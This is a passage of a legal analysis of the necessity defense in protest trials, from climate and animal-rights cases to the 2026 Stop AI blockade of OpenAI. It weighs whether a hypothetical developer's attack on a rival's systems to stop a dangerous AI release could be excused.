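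This defense is easier to establish than necessity because the statute does not require the harm averted to be greater than the harm done. Oddly, it covers only the protection of property, so a man who breaks a window to save a child rather than a painting would need a different defense. It would not help A much in England. The Act treats altering a computer's contents as damage only if the alteration physically impairs the machine, and prosecutors would more likely charge A under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which has no similar defense.

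England's Court of Appeal had already taken a stricter view in *R v Hill and Hall* (1989). Two women had carried hacksaw blades, intending to cut the fence of an American base in Wales. They hoped that protests would eventually persuade the Americans to leave, so that the Soviet Union would have no reason to attack the area with nuclear weapons. The court upheld their convictions because cutting the fence was too remote from preventing an attack, and because they did not claim that an attack was close. The Kingsnorth defendants had a similar problem, since painting a chimney does not stop emissions, but their judge let the jury decide.

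English judges have since narrowed what protesters can argue. In a 2021 appeal by activists who had stopped a deportation flight at Stansted Airport, the Court of Appeal agreed that the trial judge was right to keep necessity from the jury, although it quashed the convictions because prosecutors had used the wrong statute. In 2024, the same court restricted another part of the Criminal Damage Act, which protects people who believe the owner would have consented if he had known about the damage and its circumstances. Climate protesters had argued that owners would consent if they understood the climate crisis. The court held that the "circumstances" do not include the protester's political or philosophical beliefs, so defendants can no longer use this defense to put evidence about climate change before a jury.

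Juries can still acquit. In 2021, a London jury cleared six Extinction Rebellion protesters of damaging Shell's headquarters, even though the judge had told them that moral justification was not a lawful excuse. The verdict looks like jury nullification, which a defendant cannot count on.

### Boston and Lausanne

Two well-known acquittals did rest on necessity, but a judge decided each of them without a jury.

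In Boston, protesters had tried to block construction of a gas pipeline through the West Roxbury neighborhood. Thirteen of them wanted a jury trial at which experts would testify about climate change. Shortly before the trial in March 2018, prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, comparable to traffic tickets, which took away the defendants' right to a jury. Judge Mary Ann Driscoll let each defendant explain why they had acted, then found all thirteen not responsible by reason of necessity. Her ruling binds no other court, and the defendants faced at most a small penalty, so it is weak evidence that a judge would accept the same argument from someone facing prison.

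In November 2018, a dozen activists played a mock tennis match inside a Lausanne branch of Credit Suisse to protest the bank's fossil fuel investments. Their costumes jokingly referred to Roger Federer, whom the bank sponsored. In January 2020, a judge acquitted them of trespass on the ground of necessity, which Swiss law recognizes when someone has no other way to avert an immediate danger. An appeals court reversed the acquittal that September, and Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court upheld the trespass convictions in 2021 because the judges thought climate change was not an immediate danger in the legal sense.

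### Getting the defense to a jury

In American protest cases, the main dispute is usually over whether the jury will hear the necessity defense. Lance Long and Ted Hamilton argued in *The Climate Necessity Defense* (2018) that judges are often wrong to exclude it in climate cases, because protesters can offer enough evidence on each element for a jury to consider.

A judge who allows the necessity defense may later withdraw it. Five activists known as the Delta 5 blocked an oil train in Washington State. According to Common Dreams (2016), theirs was the first trial over a climate protest in which an American judge allowed the defense. He then told the jury not to consider it. The jurors acquitted the five of blocking the train but convicted them of trespass, and one reportedly thanked them for "the education." Seattle Weekly called the outcome a victory because nobody went to jail and the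 railroad could not demand compensation for the delay. The outcome did not vindicate the necessity defense, however, since the jury had been told to ignore it.

On October 11, 2016, activists in four states closed valves on pipelines carrying oil from Canada. The Climate Disobedience Center's *Reflections from the Minnesota Valve Tuners Trial* recounts that the Minnesota defendants kept their right to plead necessity through two rounds of appeals. After the prosecution presented its case, the judge acquitted them for lack of evidence that they had damaged the pipeline, so they never got to use the defense.

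Ken Ward closed a valve in Washington State on the same day. The trial judge did not let him plead necessity. The first jury could not reach a verdict, and the second convicted him of burglary. In *State v. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed the conviction, holding that the judge had violated Ward's constitutional right to present a defense. Ward had spent decades on lawful environmental work and could offer evidence that it had failed, so a jury should have decided whether he had a reasonable legal alternative. The state's supreme court took the same approach to the Reverend Taylor's railroad protest two years later.

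Ward's act is the best precedent for act 3 among the climate cases. He used bolt cutters to reach the valve and stopped the flow of oil himself, without needing to persuade a legislature. But he interrupted the pipeline only for hours, and the court decided only that he should have a chance to convince a jury. A federal trial judge in Washington State, bound by Judge Boochever's ruling about the Tucson tax office, might have denied even that chance to someone who closed a valve to protest climate policy in general.

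### The blockade of OpenAI

The first trial of this kind about AI took place in San Francisco in 2026. The defendant was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and an organizer of Stop AI, which wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI development. Before an earlier planned trial, Stop AI had announced that the defendants, two other members, would plead necessity, arguing that OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone.

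On Saturday, February 22, 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* reports that OpenAI called 911 and that police told the protesters they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. Kaufmyn and others refused to move, so the police cited them and cut the chain. KQED reports that the offices were closed that day.

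Guido Reichstadter, the member who fastened the chain, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives. Kaufmyn later described a somewhat less immediate danger, a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. The defendants admitted what they had done and told KQED they were going to trial to draw attention to their cause.

They also wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. In November 2025, a member of the defense team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. Altman's lawyers asked a judge to throw it out, and she left the decision to the trial judge. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that the court quashed the subpoena in December. When the trial opened, the judge had not yet decided whether to allow the necessity defense, and Kaufmyn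 still hoped to reissue the subpoena if the judge allowed that defense.

Stuart Russell, a UC Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, did testify for her. According to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, he argued that companies that keep developing more capable systems should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees.

In June 2026, the jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment grounds, which would leave three convictions.

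Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. Each day served counted as two, so she had to serve seven, and she reported to jail on August 14. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Gazetteer SF reports that Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but does not mention an appeal against the convictions.

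### What the jury decided

The news reports do not make clear whether Begert gave the jury California's necessity instruction. IBTimes UK reported that Kaufmyn argued her actions were necessary and that the jury rejected the argument. This suggests that Begert gave the instruction, but a defendant can tell jurors why she acted even if the judge does not instruct them that her reasons could be a defense.

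Russell's appearance does not settle the question either, because California judges have applied a rule to animal rights activists under which a sincere but mistaken belief in necessity can negate the specific intent that some offenses require. A jury convicted Wayne Hsiung of trespass and conspiracy after he entered poultry farms to film the animals and remove some of them. On appeal in 2026, he argued that the trial judge had excluded evidence he needed for his defense. Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, reads the decision as rejecting necessity itself. But according to Notice Registry's summary, the court also considered whether Hsiung could argue that he sincerely but wrongly believed necessity permitted the trespass.

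Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business sounds like an offense of that kind. Begert could therefore have admitted Russell's testimony as evidence that Kaufmyn sincerely believed the danger was real, and still refused to instruct the jury on necessity.

A belief in necessity may have helped some other San Francisco defendants in this indirect way. Seven protesters against the war in Gaza stood trial in 2026 for blocking the Golden Gate Bridge for four hours. KTVU's *Defendants testify about GG Bridge shutdown for Gaza war protest* reports that one of them testified that he thought a "necessity principle" covered them. The jury convicted them of several misdemeanors but could not agree on felony conspiracy, the most serious charge. American Community Media's *'Moral Conviction is Not Criminal Intent'* reports that their defense centered on intent. It is impossible to tell from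 the hung jury whether the point about necessity persuaded any juror.

A's directors could try the same argument if California charged them with conspiracy. They would have to show that they really thought the law allowed the attack, not just that they thought it was morally right and hoped a court would agree. A memo from their lawyers warning that the attack was probably a crime would make that very difficult.

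If Begert did give the necessity instruction, Kaufmyn had to prove all six of its requirements, and the jury could have convicted her because she failed to prove just one. Her case was weak on several. The risk she described was one to three years away, which is hard to call an emergency. The police had offered her a lawful place to protest. And because the offices were closed, the chain could have done little to slow OpenAI's research. When Reichstadter described the group's success, he said its blockades had attracted attention around the world. That makes them an attempt to persuade other people, like the protest in the Tucson tax office.

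Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her after Russell's testimony. But the jurors could have believed every word of it and still convicted her, so the verdict is poor evidence of what ordinary people think about the danger from AI. Nor can A use it to predict how a jury would respond to a better case. Kaufmyn's other objections to AI create another difficulty. In her statement to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, recorded while she was in jail, she said the technology might kill everyone, but she also objected to surveillance, job losses and the use of AI in war. These may all be good reasons to oppose AI companies, but a prosecutor would say they describe a political campaign rather than an emergency.

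### Extinction testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Russell also testified in another trial about OpenAI that spring. Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and others of betraying their promise to run it as a nonprofit. On April 30, 2026, in federal court in Oakland, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Russell from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, SecurityWeek reports.

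Russell could still describe lesser risks, and eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* lists cybersecurity threats and misalignment among the subjects he covered. This testimony didn't affect the result. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims.

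Musk's claims were about promises and money, and OpenAI could have broken its promises whether or not AI is dangerous. Testimony that everyone might die would have added little on whether it broke them, and might have frightened the jury into deciding the case on something else. The ruling therefore does not mean that federal judges consider extinction too speculative for a courtroom.

The danger would be central to A's defense only if the judge allowed A to argue necessity. Suppose prosecutors charge A under the federal hacking statute and persuade the judge before trial that Congress left no room for necessity. What B's system might have done would then be irrelevant to whether A broke into B's computers. The judge could exclude nearly all of A's evidence, possibly including the engineers' testimony about why they did it, for the same reason Gonzalez Rogers excluded part of Russell's. The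 court kept the Vermont Yankee demonstrators' experts from testifying in much the same way.

Barring a necessity defense can decide the verdict. The animal rights activist Zoe Rosenberg admitted taking chickens from a California slaughterhouse, where she said they were suffering and about to die. A jury convicted her in 2025, and Dorf on Law's *Acquittal, Nullification, and Winning by Losing* (2025) attributes the conviction partly to the judge's refusal to let her present a necessity defense.

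### From protesters to a developer

A would bring better evidence to court than Kaufmyn, who relied on an expert's general warnings. A could call engineers who had tested similar systems, and it could name the system it feared and the date of that system's release. Reichstadter wrote in December 2025 that "we do not know which day will be the last" on which the race could be stopped. A has a much stronger argument about imminence because it knows that day for B's system.

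But B holds the most important evidence, and the quashed subpoena suggests that a defendant may not get it. A could argue that B's test results bear directly on whether this system was deadly, while Altman's opinions about AI were less relevant to a case about a padlocked door. B would reply that A wants its trade secrets. If the judge agreed with B, A might have to prove that a system was dangerous without showing the jury how it behaved.

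A's means are also more direct than a protester's, because act 3 disables the model, while chaining a door on a Saturday leaves it untouched. Only the protesters who closed pipeline valves came close to this, and even they knew the oil would flow again within hours. Act 1 is more like the blockade, although B's test results would give a regulator far more to act on than a padlocked door would.

A's case is much worse because of the damage. The Kingsnorth jury excused about £35,000 of damage, and the Boston and Lausanne defendants mostly caused inconvenience. A jury willing to excuse a painted chimney may not excuse $10 billion in property damage and a hospital losing its computers. Protesters also gain nothing for themselves and usually wait to be arrested, so jurors can admire them even while convicting them, whereas A is a competitor that would profit from B's collapse.

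Protesters' lawful options are mostly letters, petitions and lobbying, and protesters can sometimes show that these have failed for years. A, by contrast, can pause its own work or take technical evidence to a regulator with the power to act on it. Anyone who fears AI can now also point to a lawsuit. *Just the Docs* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a fifth company in November 2026 to freeze the development of the most advanced AI. Two months earlier, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster. If the judge dismisses the case because the nonprofits have no right to sue, later defendants will cite it as proof that they could not have sued either. Until then, prosecutors can cite it as a legal alternative, and A would have to explain why it did not offer the nonprofits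 its own test results.

The rate at which protesters win is a poor guide to A's chances. Many protesters want a trial because it brings publicity, so they admit the facts and contest charges that other defendants would settle. Even so, only seven of the 26 people arrested on the Golden Gate Bridge went to trial, and the others' cases ended in plea deals or dismissals. A's directors would have strong reason to avoid a trial. Kaufmyn risked at most a year in jail and served a week, but an intrusion that cut off a ventilator could carry a life sentence. Prosecutors could use that threat to get a guilty plea before any jury heard the necessity defense.
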